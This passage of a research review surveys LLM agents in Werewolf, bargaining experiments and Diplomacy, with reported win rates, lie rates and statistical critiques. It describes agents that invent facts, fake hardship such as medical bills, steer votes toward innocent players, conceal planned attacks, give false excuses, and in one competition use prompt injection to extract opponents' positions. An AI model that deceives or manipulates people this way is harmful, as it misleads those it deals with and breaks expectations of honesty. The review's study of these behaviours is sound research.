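With 30 games, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.09, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 0.12. Among Gemini players, the win rate with the trained policy was 0.30 higher than with no policy (95% confidence interval roughly 0.06 to 0.54) and 0.33 higher than with random tactics (0.10 to 0.57). Both intervals exclude zero, though a strict correction for the number of comparisons would weaken the evidence for these differences.

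The trained policy's lead over tactics chosen by the LLM was only 0.08 (interval −0.16 to 0.32). Among GPT-4 players, even its 0.18 lead over having no policy could be chance (−0.06 to 0.43). Averaged across the two sets of games, its lead is 0.24 over having no policy (0.07 to 0.41) and 0.11 over the LLM's own choices (−0.06 to 0.28).

Choosing a tactic that suited the situation probably helped. The version that chose tactics at random did no better than the one without tactics, which suggests that variety alone wasn't responsible for the improvement. But 30 games per cell are too few to show whether training the policy was better than asking Gemini to choose.

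Among Gemini players, the trained agent also drew fewer votes than the agent without a policy (1.10 per game against 1.73). Among GPT-4 players, both drew 1.87, so any benefit from the policy there didn't come from making the agent look less suspicious.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues fixed the roles dealt and the night actions, and used the same kind of agent for every player on one team. The trained policy improved the village's results more than the Werewolves', which they attribute to the Werewolves' already high win rate. RLGaming reports a similar pattern in Mafia.

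### How often each role chose to deceive

An appendix gives the tactics that GPT-4 chose in the 120 training games, by the role each player started with:

| Starting role | Deceptive evidence | Deceptive accusation | Deceptive defence | All deceptive tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 39.1% | 24.2% | 11.9% | 75.2% |
| Robber | 12.0% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 22.7% |
| Insomniac | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 10.8% |
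| Villager | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Seer | 1.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Troublemaker | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

GPT-4 mostly deceived when its role gave it a reason to. It deceived most often as the Werewolf. The Robber and the Insomniac came next because players in those roles can find out during the night that they have become Werewolves.

These are GPT-4's choices before training, and Jin and colleagues don't publish the same figures for the trained policy. So we don't know whether the trained agent won more often by lying more often, lying at better moments or telling the truth more effectively.

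The paper's examples show the trained agent deceiving others while on the village's side. In one, a player who began as the Seer invents a claim about Player 2's night action to cast suspicion on Player 2. In another, a swap has turned a Werewolf into the Robber without its knowledge. When the original Seer accuses it, it claims to be the Seer and calls its accuser a Werewolf. Both players are now on the village's side, so the lie works against its own team.

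A player may also accuse one player and vote for another. In a full game printed in the paper, a player in the same position announces that Player 2 is the Werewolf, then votes for Player 1. Player 1 was the Werewolf, and the vote helped the village win.

### The Stackelberg Speaker: training the message itself

Jin and colleagues' policy picks from six labels and leaves the writing to the LLM. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, instead train a model to rewrite a message to influence the next person to speak. The title refers to an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, so the leader benefits from predicting the response.

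During training, a large commercial model drafts a message and writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear next and three that it wouldn't. A smaller model, the Refiner, produces eight rewrites of the draft. A third model, which stays unchanged, estimates how likely each of the six replies would be after each rewrite. The reward is:

reward = sum of log P(desired replies) − sum of log P(undesired replies)

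Doubling the probability of one desired reply, or halving the probability of an undesired one, adds about 0.69 to the reward. Training then makes the Refiner more likely to produce the rewrites that scored above the average of their group of eight. A real game uses only the draft and a single rewrite.

The reward depends on whether the next player is likely to say something useful to the speaker, not on whether the speaker wins. As in Jin and colleagues' method, the agent gets no reward for telling the truth.

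Zhang, Ye and colleagues added the Refiner to two existing agents in each of three games. When these agents played in mixed groups, the overall win rate rose in all six cases, by 2 to 8 percentage points. When a whole village team used the Refiner in Werewolf, its win rate rose from 18% to 52% over 50 games. Prompting an untrained model to make the messages more persuasive raised the win rate to only 22%, so the training evidently mattered. Almost all of the benefit came from encouraging desired replies, since the team still won only 18% of games with a version trained just to prevent undesired ones.

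In another test of the Refiner, 16 volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI players. The best agent with the Refiner won 44.1% of its games, compared with 41.3% for the same agent without it and 40.0% for the volunteers. With only 80 games in total, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### A second test of the six tactics

The same researchers re-ran Jin and colleagues' agents on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 500 five-player games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf:

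| Agent | Village win rate | Werewolf win rate | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither beliefs nor tactics | 56.1% | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| Beliefs, no tactic policy | 54.6% | 40.9% | 43.5% |
| Tactics chosen by the LLM | 54.1% | 43.9% | 45.9% |
| Tactics chosen by the trained policy | 54.2% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| Trained policy plus Refiner | 55.2% | 50.6% | 51.5% |

These figures seem to contain a mistake. The overall rates match the team rates only if agents played as the Werewolf about 80% of the time, but this version has one Werewolf among five players. Either someone swapped the team columns or the overall rates use the wrong weights.

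If the columns are swapped, the trained policy beats having no policy by 5 points. Each agent took part about 417 times, so the standard error of that difference is around 3.5 points. If the weights are wrong, the correct overall rates are about 53% with the trained policy and 52% without one. Either way, the advantage is far smaller than the 30 points Jin and colleagues found among Gemini players. A stronger model may already choose sensible tactics without help, or the original 30 games may have overstated the effect.

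### More than a change of wording

The Refiner can change what a message claims as well as how it sounds. In one published example, a Robber has taken Player 5's Werewolf card. The draft accuses Player 5 and asks the group to vote for them. The Refiner's rewrite offers a theory about the night's swaps, says that the Werewolf must be someone who wasn't involved in them, and accuses Player 1 instead. The theory is a falsification, because the Robber knows that it is now the Werewolf.

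In another example, from ordinary Werewolf, the draft has the Seer reveal its role and report that Player 5 is a Werewolf. In the rewrite, the Seer leaves out both facts, argues from Player 5's behaviour the day before, and asks for the opinion of Player 3, whom it already knows to be innocent. This keeps the Seer's role hidden from the Werewolves but withholds the best evidence from the village.

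The Refiner's messages also became longer during training. Its success therefore can't be put down to tone or phrasing alone.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested wording more directly. They saved 30 games of Werewolf at the start of each day and ran 4,335 replays of those days. In some replays, they rewrote one player's messages to change either the language (simpler or richer) or the politeness (blunter or more polite), using automatic checks to try to keep the content the same. Neither kind of rewriting changed how much other agents trusted the speaker, and no effect on votes or night actions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Before correction, the largest effect came from simpler or richer language, which changed about 4 percentage points more of the other players' votes than a neutral paraphrase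 did.

This experiment used a different model from the Stackelberg Speaker, and each change lasted only one game day. The politeness results are less reliable, because both human reviewers thought the meaning had survived in only 8% of the indirect rewrites they checked. Still, the experiment makes it more likely that the Refiner's gains came from new arguments, different targets and direct appeals rather than from style.

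### Later systems

Some later Werewolf agents choose their strategy without training. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) describes an agent that uses prompts to switch between an Attack and a Support strategy. The agent in *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) also decides whether to speak. A model scores each possible contribution for qualities such as strategic usefulness and the risk of revealing a secret. For a role that secretly supports the Werewolf, the developers planned the main lie in advance by giving the instruction to pose as the Seer so much weight that the agent almost always retrieves it.

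Other researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train the LLM itself. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every seat in Werewolf and rewarded whichever side won. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. This links concealment with survival, but doesn't show that training made the model lie more.

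Rewarding the agent for winning also reinforced bad messages that happened to come from the winning side. Jiang and colleagues therefore started with examples of expert human play and had GPT-5 filter out turns that were unnatural, badly formatted or poorly reasoned. The filter did not check for truth. Training easily failed without the expert examples and the filter.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that rewarding an agent only for winning produced no sustained improvement in One Night Werewolf. A win depends on many messages and on other players' mistakes, so it is weak evidence that a particular message helped. Jin and colleagues had made the problem easier by training an agent to choose among six tactics rather than to compose a whole message. Bargaining researchers have similarly evolved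 policies that choose among a few emotions.

The researchers then tried a more specific reward. They trained a Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf survives, to direct the other players' votes towards an innocent player of its choice. During training, the rate at which votes hit the target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B, 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and between 2% and 6% for three other models. Succeeding at this task means getting others to act on a suspicion the Minion knows is mistaken.

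Zhang, Zhai and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion may increase an agent's influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. Trying to influence others can also hurt honest players. In ordinary Werewolf, prompting village agents to plan how to influence others cut one model's win rate from 21% to 12%. Prompting them to work out who the werewolves were as well raised it to 34%.

Rewarding village agents for both identifying roles correctly and influencing the group's votes worked much better than rewarding wins alone. This training raised their win rate in nine-player Werewolf from about 10% to at least 95%. In 100 games against each of nine other models playing the werewolves, they won between 72% and 96%. The reward measures accuracy only in the agent's private beliefs about who is who, and doesn't require the agent to tell the other players the truth.

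## Bargaining agents: changing emotion, warmth and dominance to get a better price

Haggling measures success more finely than a hidden-role game, because a buyer that bargains slightly better pays slightly less. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a buyer agent that changes its emotion from one message to the next to get a lower price. It uses simulated evolution to search for a good way of moving between emotions, whereas other researchers give buyers and sellers a fixed persona for the whole negotiation.

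### How EvoEmo picks an emotion

The buyer is always in one of seven emotional states: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. It starts as neutral. A 7×7 table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other or staying in the same one, and each row adds up to 1. In an invented example, the row for sadness might give a 50% chance of staying sad, 20% of moving to fear, 10% to anger and 5% to each of the other four states.

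On every turn, the program finds the row for the current emotion, draws the next emotion at random using the probabilities in that row, and adds a line such as "You feel [angry]" to the buyer's prompt. The LLM then reads the conversation and writes a message with an offer.

This rule depends only on the buyer's current emotion, not on the seller's last message or price, although Long and colleagues describe the policy as adapting to the negotiation. Revac_8's selector, by contrast, reads an analysis of the game before it picks a tone. Any response EvoEmo's buyer makes to what the seller said comes from the LLM, which generates the reply of a sad or angry buyer.

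The table itself comes from a genetic algorithm, a search method that copies, mixes and randomly alters its best candidates:

1. The program creates 20 policies, each with its own table and a set of random emotion sequences, such as neutral, sad, sad, afraid.
2. Each policy haggles with a seller model and gets a reward.
3. Policies with higher rewards are more likely to become parents. The best quarter also survive unchanged.
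4. In crossover, a new sequence takes its beginning from one parent and its end from another.
5. In mutation, the program replaces some emotions in a sequence with random ones.
6. The program counts the transitions in the new sequences and updates the table, giving 70% weight to the old probabilities and 30% to the new counts. It then repeats the cycle, for five generations in all.

As an example of the last step, suppose sadness appears 40 times in a policy's sequences and anger follows it 10 times. After a small correction for rare transitions, the new estimate of the probability that anger follows sadness is (10 + 0.1) / (40 + 0.7) = 0.248. If the old probability was 1/7, the updated probability is 0.7 × 0.143 + 0.3 × 0.248 = 0.174.

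### The reward

A negotiation that ends without a deal scores zero. Otherwise, leaving out a constant multiplier, the score is:

reward = savings / (1 + log of the number of rounds)

A buyer who saves 30% in 4 rounds scores 0.30 / (1 + 1.386) = 0.126. One who saves 35% in 12 rounds scores 0.35 / (1 + 2.485) = 0.100, so the quicker deal scores better even though the buyer pays more. The 12-round buyer would have to save about 44% to match it.

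The reward doesn't measure truthfulness, just as the One Night Ultimate Werewolf policy learned only from wins. The algorithm changes only the emotions, so it can't select individual lies. But if sad buyers tend to make up sad stories and those stories lower the price, it will favour sadness.

### EvoEmo's results

Long and colleagues tested EvoEmo on 20 scenarios from CraigslistBargain, a standard set of negotiation cases, with prices from $50 to $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, which made nine pairs. The buyer had no assigned emotion, one fixed emotion or an evolved policy. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 2,700 negotiations.

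The EvoEmo buyers saved the most in all nine pairs, reached a deal almost every time and needed fewer rounds. Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted often got a better price than buyers with no assigned emotion, but negotiations broke down more often with fixed negative emotions than with positive ones. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded mainly to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear. Gemini sellers barely responded to any fixed negative emotion.

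Long and colleagues chart EvoEmo's lead over the baselines without printing the values, but they do give figures for how the policy improved as it evolved:

| Generations | Savings | Deals reached | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. The main text defines savings as the percentage off the asking price, but the appendix defines them as the discount divided by the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost. If a seller asks $1,000 for something that cost $500 and accepts $800, the buyer has saved 20% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

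The test also lacks a buyer whose emotions change at random, so we can't be sure how much the evolved table adds beyond simply varying the emotions. The policies start from random sequences, so the low savings after one generation suggest that variety alone isn't enough. But when Long and colleagues made the emotional changes more random, savings rose from 18.1% to 41.5%, although the haggling took about three rounds longer.

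### Emotional words or tougher offers?

In EvoEmo, the same model receives the emotion label and writes both the buyer's offers and the wording around them. An angry buyer might therefore pay less because its anger moved the seller, or because the label made it bid lower and concede more slowly. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to fix the sequence of offers and change only the wording. Without that test, EvoEmo is better evidence that emotion labels change negotiations than that emotional language persuades sellers.

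Long and colleagues also tested the policies against the same seller models they had evolved against, so a policy could easily have learned a weakness of GPT-5-mini that other sellers don't share. No human sellers took part. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that when two LLMs bargain, the outcome reflects both one agent's skill and the other's peculiarities. Their alternative is a simulated opponent with known rules and limits.

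Only the buyer was supposed to be given an emotion, but the published seller prompt also has a field for a "primary emotional state". In several of the printed dialogues the sellers sound miserable, and one says it is "really sad" to let a road bike go. The field may have been filled in for those runs, or the sellers may have been imitating the buyers.

### Invented hardship

The dialogues show buyers making false statements to get a lower price. In one, a seller asks $3,000 for a used SUV, and the buyer is instructed to aim for about $2,700. The buyer says $2,000 is all it has left after its medical bills. It later says $2,500 would leave it with no money for groceries, then buys the car for $2,500. The buyer prompt has no field for medical bills or a bank balance, so the model seems to have made them up. In another dialogue, a buyer says it would have to skip meals to pay $85 for a chandelier,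 then pays $100.

These are false statements, but it's hard to say how far EvoEmo encouraged them. The buyer's prompt already tells it to "use emotional tactics to influence seller", and Long and colleagues don't count the buyer's false statements with and without evolution.

Sellers in the EvoEmo experiment manipulated buyers, for example by inventing other interested buyers or threatening to raise the price after five more rounds. The paper claims that EvoEmo taught them to do this, but that can't be right for the experiment it describes, in which only the buyers evolved. A likelier explanation is the sellers' prompt, which told them to get the highest possible price and promised them a 10% commission.

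Other false statements seem to come from confusion. In the road-bike negotiation, the seller refuses $600 and then makes a "final offer" of $500. The buyer thanks it for agreeing to $600, and the deal falls through.

### Warm and dominant agents

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied manner on a much larger scale by running a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and faced every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan (2026) announced in June that the journal PNAS had published the study, and a separate MIT Sloan article gives the total as more than 180,000 negotiations. The results below come from the 2025 version.

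One of the three negotiations was over the price of a chair, so whatever one side gained, the other lost. The other two, in which a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a candidate who cares most about location could accept a later start date in exchange for the city they want.

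GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness, sympathy and understanding of the other side) and for dominance (assertiveness, competitiveness and self-interest). An agent could score high on both. These were the main associations:

| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | No significant difference |
| Points earned when there was a deal, several issues | Fewer | More |
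| Joint value when there was a deal, several issues | No significant difference | Less |
| Points earned over all negotiations, several issues | More | No significant difference |
| Other agent's rating of the experience | Higher | No significant difference |

Warm agents could earn more overall despite earning less per deal, because they reached more deals and a failed negotiation earned little or nothing. Suppose a warm agent makes a deal 90% of the time and earns 40 points from each, while a cold one makes a deal 70% of the time and earns 50. If failure earns nothing, the warm agent averages 36 points per negotiation and the cold one 35.

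Vaccaro and colleagues also analysed the transcripts and found that agents with warmer prompts expressed gratitude more often (a correlation of 0.67) and used more positive language. Agents with more dominant prompts hedged less and asked more direct questions.

This doesn't show that warmth caused the extra deals. Participants wrote whole prompts, and someone who asks for a friendly agent may also tell it to compromise or to avoid walking away. The statistical model included only warmth and dominance, so its estimate for warmth would include the effects of those other instructions. A better test would change only the instructions about manner in each prompt and rerun the same negotiations.

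Comparing only the negotiations that ended in a deal can also make warmth seem to lose points when it doesn't. If warm agents reach deals in difficult negotiations that others would abandon, more of their deals will be ones with little to gain, which lowers their average points per deal.

The most successful prompts also did much more than set a tone. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection (text that another model mistakes for an instruction) to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Opposing agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The best all-round agent prepared at length before negotiating, working out its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' ratings.

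### Aggressive instructions in a real marketplace

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then bargained for a week without human help. In the real version of the market, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic ran three more versions in parallel for research.

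Some employees asked for a friendly agent, and others wanted it to bargain hard. Claude read the interviews to identify the people who had asked for aggression. Their items sold for about $6 more than other people's, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.275). Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, which was also not significant (*p* = 0.778).

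The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it pretended to wipe away a tear while haggling over a broken folding bike. The agent paid $65 for the bike when Claude Opus 4.5 represented the seller. In another version of the market, where the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the seller, the same buyer got it for $38.

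Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The evidence about models is stronger than the evidence about instructions because Anthropic assigned models at random in two of the four versions, while the employees chose their own bargaining styles.

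But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of aggression. The published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$3.30 to +$4.50 for the difference in what aggressive buyers paid, so aggression could have saved them as much as a better model did. For aggressive sellers, the interval is about −$0.80 to +$2.70, which also includes an effect as large as that of Opus. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its finding and that of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

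The setting was also friendly, because the agents represented colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods. One colleague asked his agent to come across as "nice and not a haggler". An aggressive manner might have more effect between companies that never expect to deal with each other again.

### How often models lie when they bargain

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured lying, which neither the competition nor Project Deal did. It ran 13 models against one another in exercises adapted from business-school courses: a price negotiation, a job negotiation and a licensing deal. In 68 price negotiations with trained business students, GPT-5 took 60% of the available gains, but it had no such advantage in a job negotiation with several issues.

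In the contests between models, GPT-5 was the judge of lying. It read each transcript and both sides' private instructions, then listed every lie. A negotiator lied if it invented a fact or an authority to gain leverage ("my boss won't allow it"), misstated its own limits or alternatives, or misstated a rule. Opinions, preferences and vague statements such as "budget is tight" did not count. By these rules, a seller who hints at strong interest instead of inventing a rival bid probably hasn't lied.

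The table gives lies per 100 messages for eight of the models, without any extra planning tools:

| Model | All negotiations | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 24.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
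| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 35.4 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 6.7 |

Most of these models lied more when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with nothing else to trade relies on claims the other side can't check, about costs, urgency and rival offers. But Gemini 3 Pro lied twice as often when there were several issues. A single lie rate for a model can therefore be misleading.

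Prompts that made the agents track the negotiation and plan each round had no consistent effect on lying. With these prompts, Claude Opus 4.5's lying rate fell from 26.8 to 19.1, while GPT-4.1's rose from 32.9 to 45.7.

The lie counts depend heavily on the judge. Two people who labelled 96 transcripts agreed only moderately on the number of lies (a correlation of 0.64). Of the eight models tried as judges, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the two people's average, at 0.755, while three others were below 0.25. GPT judges were also slightly harsher on GPT models, counting about 6 more lies per 100 messages than other judges did. That could explain part of GPT-5.2's high rate, but not the whole gap between it and Grok 4. When Zhu and colleagues removed every judge's scores for models from its own company, no model moved more than two places in the ranking by lie rate.

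The definition may also overstate how much the models meant to deceive. The judge treated anything missing from the instructions as untrue, so it could count a recruiter agent as lying for making up a detail about its company to support an offer. Models sometimes invent such details with little to gain. For example, in Project Deal, an agent arranging a free day out with a dog said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online.

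### Did liars get better deals?

Lying was associated with slightly better deals, which Zhu and colleagues measured by each side's share of the gains. The gains are what a deal is worth to both sides combined, beyond their best alternatives. If a seller would accept at least $800 and a buyer would pay up to $1,000, there is $200 to divide, and a price of $950 gives the seller $150 of it, or 75%.

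The analysis covered 3,270 deals from the job and licensing negotiations. Telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share 3.2 percentage points larger (*p* = 0.001). That is a large difference in lying, and a more typical difference, of one standard deviation, was associated with a share 1.9 points larger.

The analysis adjusted for which models were negotiating, so the link between lying and better deals isn't simply a result of stronger models lying more. But the lies may not have caused the better deals, because an agent that bargains harder in a particular negotiation may both lie more and concede less. The analysis also adjusted for each side's reputation score. Another LLM judge assigned that score and was told to lower it for deception, so the effects of lying and of a bad reputation are hard to separate.

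Models could do well without lying often. Across all three negotiations, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast took almost the same average share (54.7% and 55.3%), although Gemini told more than twice as many lies per message. GPT-5 took the most, 58.2%, and its lie rate was between theirs.

The analysis left out failed negotiations, so it may overstate the link between lying and better deals. For example, a buyer that falsely claims to have only $2,000 may lose a car it could have bought for $2,500. The analysis also left out the price-only negotiations, where most of the models lied more often.

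## Diplomacy: honesty, friendly talk and broken promises

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate with the same neighbours for hours, so a lie that wins territory can later lose a player an ally. Meta tried to make its Diplomacy agent, Cicero, mostly honest. Critics called it an expert liar, partly because they and Meta meant different things by honesty.

### How the game works

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before World War I. They compete for 34 supply centres, territories that allow a player to keep armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then submits orders, which all take effect at once.

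Evenly matched units block each other, but a unit can support another player's unit, so players rarely get far without help. They spend much of their time asking for support and promising it. Promises are not binding in the ordinary game, though *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes agents that agree on joint plans through binding contracts. A player usually learns that an ally has broken a promise when the units move.

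### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. In 2022 it played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It produced each message in stages:

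1. **Plan.** The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chose Cicero's own orders.
2. **Intent.** It combined those orders with orders it wanted the recipient to give, chosen from those the recipient seemed likely to accept.
3. **Message.** The language model wrote a message to fit this intent. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the message might ask for that support.
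4. **Filters.** Other programs removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or were strategically harmful.
5. **New plan.** Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn.

Cicero's builders write that basing messages on its intended move "maximizes Cicero's honesty", so they treat a message as honest if it matches the orders Cicero plans to give at that moment. Expert players judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that based its messages on the state of the game but not on an intended move.

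This protection had gaps. The planner chose intents only for the current turn. Intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year was based on a guess about what a person would do. Intents also consisted only of orders, so they provided no check on what Cicero said about anything else, such as why it had been away.

Cicero had no equivalent of Revac_8's tone selector. Bakhtin and colleagues considered controlling its tone but decided against it, because tone is harder to label in human messages and harder for a planner to choose. Cicero learned its tone from millions of messages between human players, and its builders also showed it friendly opening messages written by experts.

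### When an honest message becomes a broken promise

Suppose Cicero is playing France, plans to withdraw its fleet from the English Channel, and tells England so. Germany then offers to help attack England, so Cicero recalculates and attacks with the fleet. Cicero broke its promise but didn't lie, because the promise matched its plan at the time. Its planner slightly favoured orders that were consistent with its conversations, but a large enough advantage from other orders could outweigh this.

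Cicero often didn't warn players that it was about to attack them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that once Cicero had decided to attack someone, its candidate messages were honest about the attack. Cicero's message filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position, so Cicero said nothing.

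After a move that annoyed an ally, Cicero often began the next conversation by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time and saying that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't repeat it to the same player.

These cases show how a lie differs from a broken promise:

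| What Cicero does | False when sent? | Broken promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to leave the Channel while planning to attack from it, then attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Promises to leave, later changes its plan and attacks | No | Yes |
| Claims it missed a message that it had in fact processed | Yes | No |

Cicero's silence before an attack is a form of concealment because, even if every message it sends is honest, its filter blocks the messages the other player most needs to see.

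An agent can also mislead without words. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of the game that bans conversation. In one game it moved into Zijlstra's territory, then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. These orders had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship. When he relaxed his defences, it attacked.

### The dispute over Cicero

For *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts of Cicero's games and found many examples of what they considered deception. In the most serious, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

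Cicero's design allows other explanations. It made a new plan after every message, so it may briefly have planned to side with England. The promise may instead have been about a later turn, for which the planner hadn't chosen any orders. We would need Cicero's recorded plans from that game to know. Either way, England received a false assurance, and the controls meant to prevent this failed.

In other examples, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and then suggested to Germany that they attack England, and it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Cicero could have made both promises sincerely and changed its plans later. But a change of plan cannot explain why it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when its servers had been down for ten minutes.

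Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. An AI system doesn't need beliefs or intentions to meet this definition. A pattern of sincere but broken promises can count if it misleads people and results from the system's pursuit of a win. The builders' standard requires only that each message match the system's plan at the time.

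The builders' paper calls Cicero "largely honest and helpful", which could be true even if it sometimes lied. One of the builders went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. That claim is hard to reconcile with Zijlstra's account, in which Cicero decides to backstab a player and stops writing to them.

### Cicero's record against people

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, so we can't tell from their paper how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The people knew a bot was playing. They entered their intended orders before each round of talks, and marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they thought were lies.

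A program extracted the moves that players promised or suggested in their messages and compared these with the players' orders. It counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the sender's final orders. It counted persuasion as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful persuasion attempts |
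|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this count, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. The measure is rough, though. Only about half of the messages the program flagged contained a broken commitment, and the program missed 29% of the real ones. It couldn't detect misleading silences, false personal claims such as having a girlfriend, or broken promises of alliance that didn't mention specific moves. The rates are also shares of all messages, so a player who chats more without promising anything looks more reliable.

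Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken commitment as deception even when the player sincerely changed plans, because it leaves the other player with a false belief. This definition is closer to Park and colleagues' than to that of Cicero's builders, yet Cicero still looks less deceptive than people by this measure.

The people in these games had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They may have distrusted Cicero because they had recognised it as the bot, which they became fairly good at by the end of a game. They were also poor judges of lies in general. Of the 162 human messages they marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies.

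People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2% of their messages to other people (45 messages).

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games despite being less persuasive than the human players, which suggests that it won mainly through better moves. An ablation by Wongkamjan and colleagues supports this. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which some copies sent their normal messages, some only messages about moves, and some random messages from old games. The best setting gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), which is not a detectable difference. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Conversation may matter more with human allies.

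### Which tactics go with success

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examines what successful human players talk about. The researchers used an LLM judge to label messages from 4,000 online games for eight tactics, then compared each player's tactics with the supply centres they gained in the same game year.

| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with centres gained |
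|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses plans and goals for moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 |
| Share information | Passes on news about a third player | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Speculates or justifies moves | 0.18 |
| Apologies | Expresses regret about past moves | 0.18 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient or their moves | 0.15 |
| Reassurance | Restores confidence in the recipient's position | 0.15 |
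| Personal thoughts | Expresses opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

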